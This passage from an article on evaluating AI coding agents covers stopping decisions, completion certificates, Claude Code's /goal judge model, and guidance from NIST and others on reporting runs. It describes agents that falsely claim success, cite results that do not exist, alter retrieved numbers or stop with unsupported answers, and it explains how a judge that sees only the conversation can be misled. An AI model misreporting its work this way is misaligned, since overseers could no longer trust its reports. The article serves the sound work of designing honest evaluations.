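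The first test used 48 artificial tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates. The researcher used 12 for development and held out 36. Each held-out task came in one sound version and eight faulty ones. In the faulty versions, the agent made errors such as citing a result that didn't exist, leaving out a required answer or altering a number after retrieving it.

| Method | Faulty versions accepted (of 288) | Sound versions not accepted (of 36) |
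|---|---|---|
| Existing stopping check | 252 | 0 |
| Language model that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score is less impressive because the faults closely matched the checks. The existing stopping check was also a weak baseline, since on these tasks it used built-in shortcuts and never called a language model. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better baseline. It caught most of the faults but also rejected half of the sound versions.

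The second test let agents continue after a rejection. It had 576 runs on 24 new tasks, and the main analysis covered 22 of those tasks. Half the runs started with all the necessary evidence and half with some of it missing. When evidence was missing, agents with the existing check and its recovery program stopped with an unsupported answer in 40 of 66 runs, while agents with certificates never did. Across both kinds of run, agents with certificates reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 for the existing check, so the certificates didn't make agents finish less often. They used about 4,650 more tokens per run, or a quarter of a cent.

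Certificates can prevent an agent from claiming success without evidence, but the scorer still has to check the result. The program relies on the contract and the record of tool results, so if the contract leaves out a requirement, the agent can get a valid certificate for incomplete work. A contract for the Sphinx bug would also be hard to write, because a good patch isn't the result of a simple calculation. A certificate could prove that the agent's final version passed the project's tests, which is useful but doesn't prove that the bug is gone.

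### A second model decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a more flexible check. As Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, a user can type /goal followed by a condition, such as that all the tests in one folder pass. Each time Claude finishes a turn, the software normally sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default a version of Claude Haiku. That model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

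- "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- "Met" ends the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" ends the goal and records it as failed.

The second model didn't do the work, so it isn't judging its own earlier claim that everything is finished. But it can't run commands or open files, and judges only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a condition that Claude's output can demonstrate, and to say how Claude should prove it. If Claude runs the wrong tests, the second model may still see a convincing list of passes.

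A limit on the length of a run can have the same weakness. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but Claude reports its progress towards that limit and the second model judges it from the conversation. An evaluator who needs a firm limit should set it in the harness. For the completion check, Claude Code also offers Stop hooks, which can run a script after every turn, and that script can run the tests itself rather than rely on what the conversation says about them.

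OpenAI has a similar command in its coding agent, Codex, and advises users to say how the agent should validate its progress and when it should stop.

Anthropic's documentation gives no error rate for the second model. A judge of this kind still accepted some false claims in Bouzenia and colleagues' experiment, so an evaluator should treat "met" as another claim of success and score the work separately. The evaluator should also keep the hidden tests out of the condition and the script, because otherwise the agent would learn from every "not yet met" that its patch had failed them.

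### Is stopping part of the skill?

One objection to these designs is that users need agents that stop at the right time. An engineer who delegates a bug doesn't want to check every ten minutes whether the patch is ready. If a harness decides when to stop, the evaluation doesn't measure the agent the engineer will use.

This is a good argument against replacing the agent's decision with an ideal one, for instance by scoring the first correct version, but not against the company's design, where the agent chooses when to stop and gains or loses by that choice. Fixed limits, hidden tests and a full count of runs restrict what the evaluator can do with the results, but the agent can still stop too early or too late.

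The objection applies more strongly to certificates and second models that an evaluator adds only for the test. Anthropic recommends that the agent in an evaluation work roughly as it does in production. If engineers will use /goal, the company should test the agent with /goal and describe the result as the success rate of the whole system. Otherwise, the company should test the agent without /goal.

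Some evaluators want to know what an agent could achieve if it never stopped too soon, for example because an attacker could easily write a loop that keeps it working. They can measure this separately. The company could repeat its 500 runs with a harness that prompts the agent to continue until the tokens run out, and again score the final submission. If agent A's success rate rose from 60% to 66%, its decisions to stop would have lowered the rate by six points. If the rate fell, the extra work would have broken more patches than it fixed. The second set of runs doubles the cost of the evaluation, but it measures the skill of stopping apart from the skill of fixing bugs.

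In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, the agents couldn't declare themselves finished. The runs therefore only partly isolate a model's ability to judge when it has solved a task, although the researchers say that they isolate it.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers repeated attempts more than stopping. In January 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, which covers agents as well as language models, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft treats the number of runs per task as a setting that balances cost against uncertainty. It suggests publishing results for each task as well as the total, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and want evaluators to report how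 much results vary between runs. Public comments closed in March, but NIST's AI news list showed no final version in early December.

NAAIMES's July 2026 guidance warns that the number of attempts affects pass@k, and asks evaluators to document how many runs they made and how they combined them. But it does not cover agent evaluations, and refers readers to other sources, including an example protocol by METR (2024). That protocol tells evaluators to give each task an appropriate token budget and number of runs, score each run and then combine the scores. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

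The Canadian AI safety institute comes closest to asking about retries. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) says that a result may describe a single try or a user who asks the same question in hundreds of ways, and that evaluators must give enough context for readers to judge how far the result applies. It also calls for a confidence interval in almost every evaluation. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval is 74% to 89%.

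Neither NAAIMES nor the Canadian institute specifically asks evaluators to report who ended each run, which submission counted or what happened to runs that reached a limit. The company could cover all of this in a short note under its results:

> We ran the agent five times on each of 100 tasks. The agent ended 460 of the runs, and the other 40 reached the token limit. It could submit up to three times per run, without feedback. We scored the last submission with hidden tests. We counted all 500 runs and repeated none.
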